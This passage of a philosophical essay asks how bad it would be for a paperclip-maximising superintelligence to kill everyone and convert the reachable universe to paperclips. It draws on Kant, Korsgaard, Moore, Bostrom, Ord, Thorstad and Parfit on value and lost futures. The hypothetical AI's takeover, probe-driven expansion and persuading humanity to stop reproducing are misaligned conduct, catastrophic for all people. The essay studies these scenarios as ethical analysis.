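The point of making paperclips also depends on there being people to use them. Korsgaard explains this with Aristotle's distinction between a process and an activity. Walking to the bank is a process, because its aim lies outside it and it is over when you arrive. Taking a walk is an activity, which you do for its own sake and can stop without having failed. An architect may love her work so much that building houses becomes an activity for her, but she can work this way only as long as somebody needs the houses and will enjoy them. The maximiser lacks even the architect's love of the work, since only finished paperclips count towards its goal.

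People can also give an old task a new point. Volunteers run steam trains on lines that lost their ordinary traffic decades ago, because they and their passengers enjoy it. It is fairly harmless for a task to lose its purpose if somebody is around to find another one, but a paperclip maximiser would leave nobody to do so.

All this concerns tools and the work of making them. Nobody made the forests for a purpose, so if destroying them is bad, it isn't because they stop doing what somebody made them for. If forests also lose their value once people are gone, there must be another reason.

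### Does value need someone to value things?

Kant wrote in section 86 of the *Critique of Judgement* (1790) that without human beings the whole creation would be "a mere waste, in vain, and without final purpose". He meant rational beings in general, so intelligent aliens would count.

Kant thought that people give the world worth through a good will, by which he meant choosing freely according to moral principles. He rejected two obvious alternatives, that people add worth by observing the world or by being happy. He argued that being seen would not give worth to a world that otherwise had none, and that people's desire to be happy doesn't explain why they should exist at all.

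Korsgaard reconstructs the reasoning behind this as follows:

1. The value of a means depends on the value of its end.
2. Most ends also have value only under certain conditions. We don't want chocolate because it was already good; it is good because we want it.
3. Wanting something isn't enough to make it good, because people can want bad things.
4. We nevertheless regard some of our ends as good, namely those we choose freely and for reasons that any rational being could accept.
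5. The capacity for this kind of choice must therefore be the source of their value.

In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) separates whether we value a thing as an end from whether its value depends on anything else. We can value a song for its own sake, not just as a means to pleasure, even if it would have no value without people's interest in it. If value does depend on people's interest, killing everyone would deprive songs, gardens and paperclips of their value.

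If rational choice can make things good, perhaps the machine's choice makes paperclips good. Korsgaard would presumably answer that the choice fails the test in step 4, since the people the machine kills could not accept its reasons. Kant also considered intelligent beings who could value things only in relation to their own well-being, and said that a world of such beings would contain purposes but no final purpose. The same would seem to be true of a world of minds that valued things only in relation to paperclips.

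Langton (2007) discusses a harder case, a woman called Maria who values nothing, including herself. If things have value only because somebody values them, it is hard to see how Maria could have any, yet most of us would say that she does. It might help to say that her capacity to choose has value whether or not she cares about it. But Maria's case becomes more difficult on Korsgaard's later reading of Kant. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard reports that she first read him as giving humanity something like intrinsic value, but came to think that, for him, all value has to be conferred.

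### The world that nobody sees

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought nobody would consider it rational to make nature beautiful if no human being could ever contemplate it. Moore, in the chapter "Hedonism" of *Principia Ethica* (1903), replied that he did consider it rational. He asks us to imagine a world with the most beautiful mountains, rivers and sunsets we can think of, and another that is simply a heap of filth. No human being has ever seen either world or ever could. Moore thinks it is still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that if we could do nothing more valuable, we would have a duty to produce it.

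Many readers share his preference, but the example may not isolate it. To compare the worlds we have to picture them, and we may be reacting to our own pleasure and disgust. It is also a very small claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore thought that beauty on its own had minimal value or none, and he later moved closer to Sidgwick's position. But he also held that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. If a is the value of admiring something beautiful, considered apart from whether the thing exists, and b is the value of the beautiful thing by itself, then somebody admiring a real and beautiful thing has the value

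a + b + c

where c belongs to the combination. Suppose that a is 3, b is 1 and c is 6. A mountain range with one admirer is then worth 10. If the machine kills the admirer, 1 is left, and if it turns the mountains into paperclips, nothing is left. Someone who agrees with Kant would put b at zero and say that everything went with the admirer. So the two philosophers disagree deeply about the source of value, but in the paperclip case they may disagree about only a tenth of the loss, or less.

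Routley (1973), in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental, ethic?*, imagined the last man on Earth spending his remaining time destroying every living thing he can, perhaps painlessly. He harms no other person, and no one will ever miss what he destroys. Yet it seems wrong, and Routley argued that ethics should recognise value in nonhuman things, including some that feel nothing. A paperclip maximiser that has already killed everyone is in much the same position, but has far more power to destroy.

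Some of our reaction to the last man may have other causes. He kills animals, whose lives can go well or badly for them, so it is better to imagine him destroying only plants. Even then, we may be condemning his callousness rather than mourning the plants. We can check by replacing him with an asteroid that burns every forest on an Earth without people or animals. If we still think something has been lost, we are not just judging his character.

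The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment: the last man on earth* compares the example with the destruction of a site at Juukan Gorge that was sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. It argues that in Western thought the destruction was wrong because the site mattered to people, whereas in Indigenous traditions the harm was done to the land itself and the people's suffering is secondary. So not everyone starts from the idea that value always comes from people.

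Routley's example also allows a compromise, on which things have value only because somebody values them, but that person need not be alive at the time. A dying woman can care whether the oak she planted will stand after her death, and we can care now what happens to the forests after the last human dies. On this view, an Earth covered in forest would still be better than one covered in paperclips, because we now have reason to prefer it. The stricter view, on which value disappears with the last person, oddly implies that once the machine has killed everyone, nothing it does to the rest of the Earth can make matters worse.

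### Pointless to whom?

If the orthogonality thesis is right, as Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will*, the machine needs no human reason for making paperclips. Paperclips are its final end, so its chain of means and ends is not the endless series that worried Aristotle. When we call its work pointless, we are applying our own standard rather than the machine's, under which a hospital is useful only as a source of metal.

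Aristotle wanted the stopping place to be an end worth pursuing in itself, not just one that somebody happens to pursue. Korsgaard similarly holds that practical reason assesses ends as well as finding means. Other philosophers confine reason to means, and on their view there may be nothing irrational about wanting only paperclips. The dispute matters less here because we can correctly judge the machine's product worthless from outside, without the machine's agreement. But we can't expect that judgement to stop the machine, which may be able to repeat the whole argument and still aim only to make paperclips.

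Losing its connection to its origin doesn't make the goal worthless either. Human love seems to have arisen because people who cared for their partners and children tended to leave more descendants. Yet adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes, and nobody thinks their love is pointless. People value love for itself, whatever first produced it. If the paperclips are worthless, it must be for some other reason.

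The comparison is limited because evolution never intended anything, while the person who ordered the paperclips did. The machine may have betrayed that person, whereas adoptive parents have betrayed nobody. But wronging the person would have no bearing on the worth of what the machine made. If a servant sent out for paperclips came back with a masterpiece, he would also have ignored his instructions, but the masterpiece would be no less valuable.

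The paperclips are worthless because they are tools that nobody is left to use, and they have no other quality, such as beauty, that might give them value without users. The same reasoning applies to the AI that eliminates cancer by killing everyone, since people wanted to eliminate cancer so they could go on living.

This means that the paperclips can't make up for any of what was destroyed to make them, but we can't infer from it how great the loss was. Their pointlessness may not even be a loss separate from the deaths, unless, as the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues, the value of much of what people do now already depends on later generations. Imagine an automatic press in a forgotten, locked warehouse that stamps out a thousand paperclips from its last reel of wire and stops. Those paperclips are as pointless as any the maximiser could make, but almost nothing has been lost. The two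 cases differ enormously because of what each machine used up and what might otherwise have become of it.

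## How much future value could be lost?

A machine that turned galaxies into paperclips would prevent them from being used for anything else. Estimates of the value that could be lost range from the equivalent of four more centuries like this one to numbers of lives with dozens of zeros. They differ mainly because people disagree about how long civilisation would otherwise have lasted, and about whether each addition of a good thing adds as much value as the last. The estimates all rest on the assumption that a good life that never happens counts as a loss, which some philosophers deny.

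### Bostrom's arithmetic

The stars are burning now, whether or not anyone uses their energy. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asked how many lives an advanced civilisation could support with the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. His estimate has four steps:

1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars, or ten trillion.
2. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second.
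3. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations per second or fewer, so one star could run about 10^25 simulated human minds at once.
4. All the stars together could run 10^13 × 10^25 = 10^38 minds.

If each life lasts a century, a civilisation that arrives a century late forgoes 10^38 lives. A century has about 3.16 billion seconds, so the civilisation forgoes about 3 × 10^28 lives for each second of delay. Bostrom gives 10^29, which is about three times too high, but his argument would hold even if the error were much larger.

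Bostrom also gives a figure that doesn't depend on digital minds. If ten billion biological people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and each second of delay would mean about 32 trillion fewer lives (Bostrom says more than ten trillion). The digital figure is 10^15 times higher, so the estimate depends far more on whether computers can host people than on the exact number of stars.

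Bostrom concludes from these numbers that safety matters far more than speed, even though technology that let people settle the supercluster one second earlier would add more lives than any charity could hope to save. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 per cent of what they could provide. A catastrophe that prevents settlement altogether wastes all of it, so reducing the chance of one by a single percentage point is also worth 1 per cent. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom values that one point at more than 10 million years of delay. Any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. In the same year, he also advised building superintelligence as soon as possible, which is consistent with this conclusion because he believed that doing so would lower the overall risk.

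Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost by delaying expansion into space. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that many later writers use the phrase for the value lost if expansion never happens or goes wrong, as it would with a paperclip maximiser. Bostrom's assumptions imply that about 10^30 biological lives, or 10^45 digital ones, could be lived over a billion years.

### How far the machine could reach

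The supercluster is only a small part of what a machine could reach from Earth. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could send self-copying probes to other galaxies, using technology that nobody has built but that known physics allows. Robots would take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. Energy from the first collectors would speed up the mining, so the job would take about 31 years. The collectors would then power the launch of small probes, each carrying a 30-gram device that could copy itself using material it found on arrival.

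Launching probes at every reachable galaxy would take at most six hours of the collectors' output. If the device weighed 500 tonnes, the launches could take up to 11,400 years, which is still short compared with journeys of millions or billions of years. The number of galaxies the probes could reach depends on their speed, which depends on how they slow down on arrival.

| Launch speed | Rocket used for slowing down | Galaxies within reach |
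|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 4.13 billion |

The number of galaxies that probes could reach is limited because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, and a probe that sets off too slowly or too late will never arrive at the more distant ones. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated the furthest limit that physics allows and called the region within it the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, roughly 5 per cent of those we can now observe, and at least 10^21 stars. Ord's count is higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because he allows for travel at the speed of light, and because they based theirs on bright galaxies only.

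The affectable universe has 10^21 stars, 100 million times as many as Bostrom assumed. At ten billion people per star, it could hold 10^31 people at once.

A paperclip maximiser could use the same probes, so it could ruin any region that people could have settled, but nothing beyond. *Losing the Future*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, says that no disaster on Earth can affect more than a few billion galaxies. The damage would take a very long time to spread. After ten thousand years, even a machine expanding at nearly the speed of light would have reached only the stars within ten thousand light years of Earth.

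Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know why we see no aliens, and did not predict that anyone would carry out their plan. They admit that their fission rocket may be too optimistic, since even a small drop in its efficiency would make slowing down much harder. But the total would still be enormous unless the number of reachable galaxies fell by a factor of a million or more.

### Delay, decline and ending

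The number of stars tells us how large a civilisation could be at one time, but not how long it would last. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, combines the two by drawing the future as a curve. The height of the curve, v(t), is the value that humanity is creating at time t, and the curve stops at time τ, when humanity ends. The total value of the future is the area under the curve. If we count by centuries instead, and T is the number of centuries left, it is the sum

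V = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T

The value of the future is the average value of a century multiplied by the number of centuries to come. A typical species lasts about a million years, Earth should remain habitable for about a billion, and descendants who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times longer than that. Ord thinks there could be a billion or more future centuries, and that their average value could be at least a billion times this century's. The whole future could then be worth more than a billion billion times the present century.

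A smaller example shows how different setbacks affect the sum. Suppose a civilisation has 10,000 centuries left and creates 1 unit of value in each of the first ten and 100 units in each of the rest.

| What happens | Total value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 999,010 | None |
| All progress is a century late | 998,911 | 99 |
| Every century is 1% worse | 989,020 | 9,990 |
| Every century is half as good | 499,505 | 499,505 |
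| Civilisation ends now | 0 | 999,010 |

The delay loses little value because it only adds a century at today's level and removes one of the better centuries at the end. In Ord's general formula, a delay of length δt loses about (v_τ − v₀)δt, where v₀ is the rate at which value is being created now and v_τ is the rate at the end. The length of the future doesn't appear in this formula, so a delay loses no more if civilisation lasts a billion years than if it lasts a million, unless the longer future also reaches a higher rate. But the loss from a permanent decline or an early end is larger the longer the future would have been. In the example, a 1 per cent chance of ending now loses as much on average as making every century 1 per cent worse, and about a hundred times as much as the delay.

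The delay reduces future value only if the end date stays fixed, as it would if civilisation ended when the stars burned out. If civilisation will instead destroy itself soon after inventing some dangerous technology, slowing all progress by a century would postpone the end too, so people would gain an extra century worth 1 unit and lose nothing. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that we know too little about how humanity will end to say whether speeding up progress in general is good.

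### A future that may not last

The example assumes that a civilisation that avoids catastrophe now will survive for all 10,000 centuries. If something else would probably have destroyed it soon afterwards, the catastrophe removes much less future value.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, examines this using a model that he credits to Ord. Every century is worth the same amount v, and in every century there is the same chance r of extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

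v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries at today's value if r is 20 per cent, and 999 if r is 0.1 per cent. Ord has put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If the risk stayed near that level for ever, a paperclip catastrophe today would destroy the equivalent of four or five future centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that would be perhaps 50 billion lives, a terrible loss but far fewer than 10^30.

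Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because they could have more people or better lives. Thorstad therefore also considers futures in which a century's value grows in proportion to its number in the sequence (linear growth) or to the square of that number (quadratic growth). The last column of the table applies the same method to cubic growth, which Ord suggests might describe a civilisation spreading through space.

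| Risk per century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 20 | 180 | 2,420 |
| 1% | 99 | 9,900 | 2 million | 590 million |
| 0.1% | 999 | 999,000 | 2 billion | 6 trillion |

Growth makes the future more valuable in every row, but it helps most when the risk is low, because the best centuries come late and civilisation must survive to reach them. The huge figures require even lower risks than those in the table. Reaching a galaxy 100 million light years away would take at least a million centuries. The chance that civilisation survives that long is about one in 10^434 if the risk per century is 0.1 per cent, and about 37 per cent if it is one in a million.

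Spreading out might itself reduce the risk, since a plague or an asteroid could not kill people around thousands of stars at once. It would protect them less against a hostile machine, which could send probes after them.

The model also implies that removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, gains only one century's worth of value, because the civilisation that is saved faces the same dangers in the next century. With r at 20 per cent, the expected future rises from four centuries to five. With r at 0.1 per cent, it rises from 999 to 1,000. Thorstad aims this argument at people who believe both that the risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value, two beliefs that are in tension in his model.

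### Will the danger pass?

The beliefs are more consistent with each other if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations may pass through a dangerous period when they first gain the power to destroy themselves, and become much safer if they survive it. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century during this period and 0.1 per cent afterwards, and that every century is worth the same.

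| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Expected future, in centuries | Gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 641 | 16 |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 111 | 2.8 |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 15.5 | 0.4 |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 4 | 0.1 |

The future is worth much more if the danger passes quickly, but Thorstad doubts that there are good grounds for expecting this. Some people hope that humanity will grow wiser, for example if all countries acted as one and so took more account of dangers to everybody. But India and China each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so uniting them with the rest would make safety less than seven times as important to their governments. Even for a country with 5 per cent, safety would be at most twenty times as important, and the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor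 than that.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner gives another reason for optimism. As people become richer, they gain less from buying more and have more to lose in a disaster, so it makes sense for them to spend more on safety. In his model, this spending can eventually push the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the dangers people fear most, such as rogue AI and engineered diseases, come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can create dangers of its own. For example, a technology for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. Each country may also leave others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

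These are good reasons not to assume that the risk will fall, but they don't show that it will stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Even a modest doubt makes a large difference. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that the risk will always be 20 per cent per century, but think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is really one in 100,000. The expected future is then

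0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 99,999 ≈ 10,003 centuries

Nearly all of this comes from the possibility you thought unlikely. The calculation supports those who think the expected loss is enormous, but it makes their estimate depend heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, an account of a later paper by Thorstad, the low risk would also have to be nearly one in a million per century, or lower, to raise the chance of surviving until Earth becomes less habitable by even one in a hundred million.

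Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, perhaps by putting one well-designed system in charge of preventing every other catastrophe. If that is possible, a paperclip maximiser would destroy the long future that such a system could have protected. But the future would probably have been short anyway if nothing can keep the risk low.

### If somebody else would use the stars

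Other civilisations might use the resources that people don't, but the sums so far have counted those resources as wasted. Bostrom limited his estimate to one supercluster partly for this reason, noting that the larger the region, the less sure we can be that nobody else will have settled parts of it before we arrive.

Suppose the resources within our reach would be worth 100 units if people used them all, but other civilisations will reach 40 units' worth before us, so we can lose at most 60. If an asteroid kills everyone on Earth, other civilisations might eventually reach half of our 60 units' worth and use it 80 per cent as well as we would have. That would create 24 units of value and reduce the loss to 36. A paperclip maximiser would occupy all the resources we would have used, so the whole 60 would be lost. If it also reached some of the other civilisations' resources before they did,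 the loss would exceed 60.

If aliens exist, human extinction is therefore less bad if an asteroid causes it, but may be worse if an expanding machine does. If the aliens would have used all our resources as well as we would, only ten million years later, then by Bostrom's reasoning the asteroid would have destroyed about 1 per cent of the value those resources could provide. If they would have filled the galaxies with suffering instead, our extinction would be worse than the loss of our own share.

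We have seen no sign of visitors from such civilisations, which is some evidence that they are not common. Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated that probes that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. For probes that set out five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the number rises to 388 million.

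We see no sign of other civilisations expanding through space, which suggests that such civilisations are rare, at least among those with time to reach us. We can't tell from this why they are rare. Intelligent life may hardly ever evolve, in which case much of the affectable universe may stay empty without us, and our extinction would waste more of it. Or civilisations may usually destroy themselves before they spread, in which case ours probably would too, and an early catastrophe would take away less future value.

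### If value has a ceiling

On the total view, twice as many equally good lives are twice as valuable, however many there are already. Other views set a limit on how good the world can become. The Saturation View does so because near-copies add less and less, but someone might accept a limit for other reasons. A simple example is the formula that MacAskill used for the nine-cell world,

φ(x) = x/(x + 1)

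where x now stands for the amount of resources that go to good lives. Suppose people could have had 1,000 units and end up with 10. On the total view, they keep 1 per cent of the value. With the formula, the value falls from about 0.999 to 0.909, so they keep about 91 per cent.

This is an illustration, not an estimate. The share of value that people keep depends heavily on how soon the curve flattens. In the formula, value reaches half its maximum at 1 unit of resources. If it took k units instead, the formula would be x/(x + k).

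| Resources at which value reaches half its maximum (k) | Value kept with 10 units instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 91% |
| 100 units | 10% |
| 1,000 units | 2% |
| 10,000 units | 1.1% |
| No ceiling | 1% |

A high ceiling therefore leads to almost the same result as no ceiling. Forethought's default version of the Saturation View is more like the lower rows than the top one, because its curve flattens only when there are very many near-copies.

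The difference matters most if the machine cares slightly about people and leaves them a small share. If it spared the Solar System and took everything else in the affectable universe, people would keep one star out of at least 10^21. On the total view, nearly all the value of the future would be lost, even though everybody alive had survived. Under the formula, people would keep 91 per cent of that value only if a tenth of one star's resources were enough to reach half the maximum. Someone who thinks a long and happy future on Earth would contain most of what is worth having might accept that assumption, but someone who thinks each new kind of life adds a great deal would not.

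Some kinds of value, such as variety, might also have a ceiling while others, such as happiness, do not. Bostrom argues that his conclusion still holds if a significant part of value keeps adding up as resources grow. Suppose that each unit of resources adds 0.1 to the value given by φ(x). With 1 unit, this extra part is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the part with a ceiling. With 1,000 units, it is 100, compared with about 1. People who end up with 10 units instead of 1,000 therefore keep only about 2 per cent of the total value.

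If the machine kills everyone and leaves nothing, all the value of the future is lost, whether or not that value has a ceiling. But if the ceiling is low, the loss is not astronomically large. Under φ(x), losing a future with 1,000 units of resources is only about 10 per cent worse than losing one with 10.

A low ceiling also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose people could either accept a machine that is certain to leave them 10 units or try to build a better one that would secure all 1,000 units but kill everyone if it failed. On the total view, they should try if the chance of success is more than 1 per cent, but under φ(x) they should try only if it is more than 91 per cent.

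## Is a future that never happens a loss?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors, but he believed the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

If only deaths matter, most people are right, because with eight billion people alive, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion and the larger one only 80 million more. But Parfit was also thinking of everyone who might live later. He observed that if civilisation's whole possible history on Earth were a single day, the part so far would be a fraction of a second.

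His ranking depends on the survivors' chance of recovering. Suppose the future is worth F if there is peace, and the survivors of the smaller war have a chance q of rebuilding a civilisation with the same future. The smaller war then loses (1 − q)F on average, and killing the survivors loses another qF. If F is so large that the deaths themselves hardly affect the comparison, the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war only when q is above one half. A paperclip maximiser leaves no survivors, so all of F disappears. But most of the people whose lives would make up F don't exist yet, and if the machine succeeds they never will. Some philosophers therefore deny that the disappearance of F is a loss at all.

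### Dying out and being extinct

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short against their will. The disagreement is about the state that follows, and there are three main positions:

- On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. Once the last person has died, nothing else about it is bad.
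- On a further-loss view, being extinct is bad too. A further loss is whatever makes extinction bad beyond the deaths and suffering of those who live through it.
- On a pro-extinctionist view, being extinct is better than continuing to exist, though few people who think so would accept killing as a way to get there.

On all three views, a catastrophe normally gets worse as it kills more people. They differ once the last person dies. On the equivalence view, extinction adds nothing to the badness of the deaths. On the further-loss view, extinction makes the catastrophe much worse, and on the pro-extinctionist view, less bad.

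All three positions therefore condemn a machine that kills everyone for their atoms. They disagree about a machine that ends humanity without killing anyone. Torres imagines a superintelligence that uses good arguments to persuade everybody to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view would presumably have no objection, a pro-extinctionist would be pleased, and a further-loss theorist would still see a tragedy. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

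A machine might also kill everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Equivalence theorists disagree about whether this would be bad. Epicurus argued that death can't harm the person who dies, because that person no longer exists. Anyone who accepts both his argument and an equivalence view will struggle to say what would be bad about such an extinction. Most people think a painless death does harm someone with years left to live. If so, eight billion such deaths would still be the worst mass killing possible.

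Torres holds a qualified equivalence view but doesn't think this view makes extinction seem mild. The despair of the last people could be worse than anything in an ordinary disaster, since they couldn't comfort each other, as people in trouble often do, by saying that it isn't the end of the world. Even the pro-extinctionist David Benatar thinks the last generation might be so miserable that it could be right to have a few more children and let the population shrink in stages. A paperclip maximiser that struck without warning would cause little of this despair.

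Pro-extinctionists have different reasons for wanting an end to humanity, and a paperclip maximiser would satisfy only some of them. People who want humans to disappear for the sake of forests and animals would gain nothing from a machine that dismantles the forests too. Pessimists who think life isn't worth the suffering it contains might regard the empty world as an improvement, so long as the machine itself doesn't suffer. Eduard von Hartmann, a nineteenth-century German philosopher, hoped that science would one day find a way to end all life in the universe, and a maximiser spreading from galaxy to galaxy might come close to doing that.

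### People who never exist

The case against counting the lost future as a loss is that people who are never conceived don't exist to lose anything, unlike someone who dies at thirty and loses the next fifty years. The philosopher Jan Narveson concluded in 1967 that we have no duty to keep humanity going. He thought we should make people happy, but that this doesn't require us to create more happy people. Philosophers call such views person-affecting because they hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone.

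Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976) tests Narveson's principle with the case of a woman who has an illness. Any child she conceives now will have a handicap. If she waits two months, she will have a healthy child, but a different one, from a different egg and sperm. If the handicapped child would still have a life worth living, conceiving now is worse for nobody, since that child would otherwise not exist. Most people still think she should wait.

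A policy that changes who meets whom also changes who is born. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described energy and resource policies that would harm life in later centuries but would also change which people were alive then, so no one could complain of being worse off. He admitted that he had not found the principle that explains why such policies are wrong. His cases are strong evidence against the idea that only effects on particular people matter, but weaker evidence that extinction is a loss, because in each case somebody will exist whatever we choose. A person could believe that any future people should be better off rather than worse off, and still not mind whether there are any.

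This indifference is harder to keep up than it looks. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) discusses the philosopher John Broome's objection that neutrality about new lives is greedy.

| Outcome | Anna's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 5 | Never exists |
| Escape | 6 | 2 |
| Shared escape | 5 | 5 |

If creating Ben is neutral, Escape ought to be better than Disaster, because Anna is better off in it. But Shared Escape seems better than Escape, since it has more total welfare and divides it equally. So if Escape is better than Disaster, Shared Escape must be too. Yet Shared Escape differs from Disaster only in that Ben exists, which we assumed makes the world neither better nor worse. Escape therefore can't be better than Disaster. Adding Ben's supposedly neutral life has cancelled out Anna's gain. By the same logic, someone who is neutral about future people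 could end up unable to say that escaping the paperclip maximiser would be better overall, even though it would save eight billion lives.

One approach is to ask what we owe to each person instead of ranking outcomes. According to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies this test to four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and traumatise them. She argues that only the pain, deaths and trauma count. On this view, knowingly building a paperclip maximiser would be wrong because eight billion people could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it, and the loss of future centuries would not make it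 more wrong.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption about merely possible people that Finneron-Burns shares with Frick. Some philosophers think being created can be good for a person even though it can't be better for her than never existing, because never existing isn't a condition she could have been in. On this account, parents who give a child a happy life have done something good for her, but it is still odd to say that a child they never had is missing out. Anyone who counts a future that never happens as a loss because of the happy lives it would have contained may have to accept, as defenders of variety do, that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anybody.

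### Miserable lives

Person-affecting views also have trouble with suffering. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will live in agony and die young. Nearly everyone thinks they have a strong reason not to conceive, even though no child will exist to benefit from that choice. If a possible person's misery can count against creating her, it is not obvious why her happiness can't count in favour.

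In other work, Frick explains the difference by comparing creating lives to making promises. You have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them, but you do have a reason not to make one you will break. Similarly, we might have to make sure that anyone we create has a good life, without having any reason to create people who will have one. The comparison matches what many people believe about having children.

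If the asymmetry is all that matters, however, the paperclip maximiser seems to do good by preventing future lives. Suppose a future contains 990 lives with a welfare of +10 and ten with a welfare of −10. Its total welfare is 9,800, but someone who counts only the bad lives scores it at −100, below the zero of an empty world. Any realistic future will contain some terrible lives, so this person must prefer an empty one, leaving aside the deaths that would bring it about.

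Benatar accepts that conclusion. According to Torres, he holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure isn't bad unless it deprives someone. People who don't want to follow him could let good lives offset bad ones but add no value beyond that. The 1,000 lives would then score zero, the same as the empty world. To say the world with people is better, they need to count happiness as adding value or find something else that extinction destroys.

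### Work that needs successors

Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people regard extinction as a catastrophic tragedy but agree less about exactly why. Several of the proposed reasons don't involve adding up possible lives.

Samuel Scheffler starts with people who are already alive. He asks you to imagine that you will live out your normal span, but that everyone else will die thirty days after you do. He expects that you would find it much harder to care about what you do, especially if you were looking for a cure for cancer or trying to reform a country. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that, in one specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than humanity's, because humanity's imminent end would do more than our own to stop other things mattering to us. The argument relies on an assumption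 about how people would react, and some might still be happy doing things like playing the piano.

Even if a machine killed everyone by surprise, so that nobody had time to lose heart, the lost future might still be bad for people who had worked toward it. Suppose a chemist spends forty years on a drug for a childhood disease and dies in her sleep the night before everyone else dies. She never suffers or learns that no child will take the drug. If we think a betrayal can harm a man who never finds out about it, we can also say that the failure of her work was bad for her. Because the loss is then bad for someone, even a person-affecting theorist could accept it. A theorist who counts only suffering and early death could not.

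This reason covers a fairly short stretch of the future. People already know that humanity won't last for ever, and they keep working anyway. The chemist needs a generation or two of patients, and a composer might hope for a few centuries of listeners, but hardly anyone's work depends on what happens in a billion years. Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending it eventually, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason.

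Machine successors would not benefit from a chemist's work on childhood diseases, because they don't catch them. A mathematician might be content for a machine to build on her theorems if it cared about mathematics and didn't just use the results to make paperclips. Scheffler has also written that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. His examples of what would disappear with humanity include graceful dancing, family celebrations and hilarious jokes. A different kind of AI might continue the dancing, but it is harder to see how it could continue somebody's family.

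### The value of humanity itself

Frick thinks we should try to keep humanity going because humanity has final value. People sometimes say something similar about an endangered language. Linguists who want to save one think the language is worth having, and that the fitting response is to see that it survives, not to maximise the number of sentences people speak in it.

Frick's reason accounts for much of Parfit's comparison. A war that kills 99 per cent of people is appalling, but humanity survives it, whereas killing the remaining 1 per cent ends something that had lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. His reason also depends much less than the total view on how many people there are. Humanity would survive as well with a few million people on one planet as it would spread across the galaxy, so Frick's reason doesn't by itself make failing to settle the galaxy a catastrophe.

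It is hard to say what makes humanity so valuable. One natural answer is our capacity to think and act for reasons. The philosopher Hans Jonas, for example, thought that if people disappeared, morality would lose its foothold in the physical world. Owen Clifton attacks this kind of answer in a paper for *The Philosophical Quarterly* that Queen's University summarises. He argues that we have reason to make people rational but no reason to create rational people, which is a stronger form of the old objection to creating happy people.

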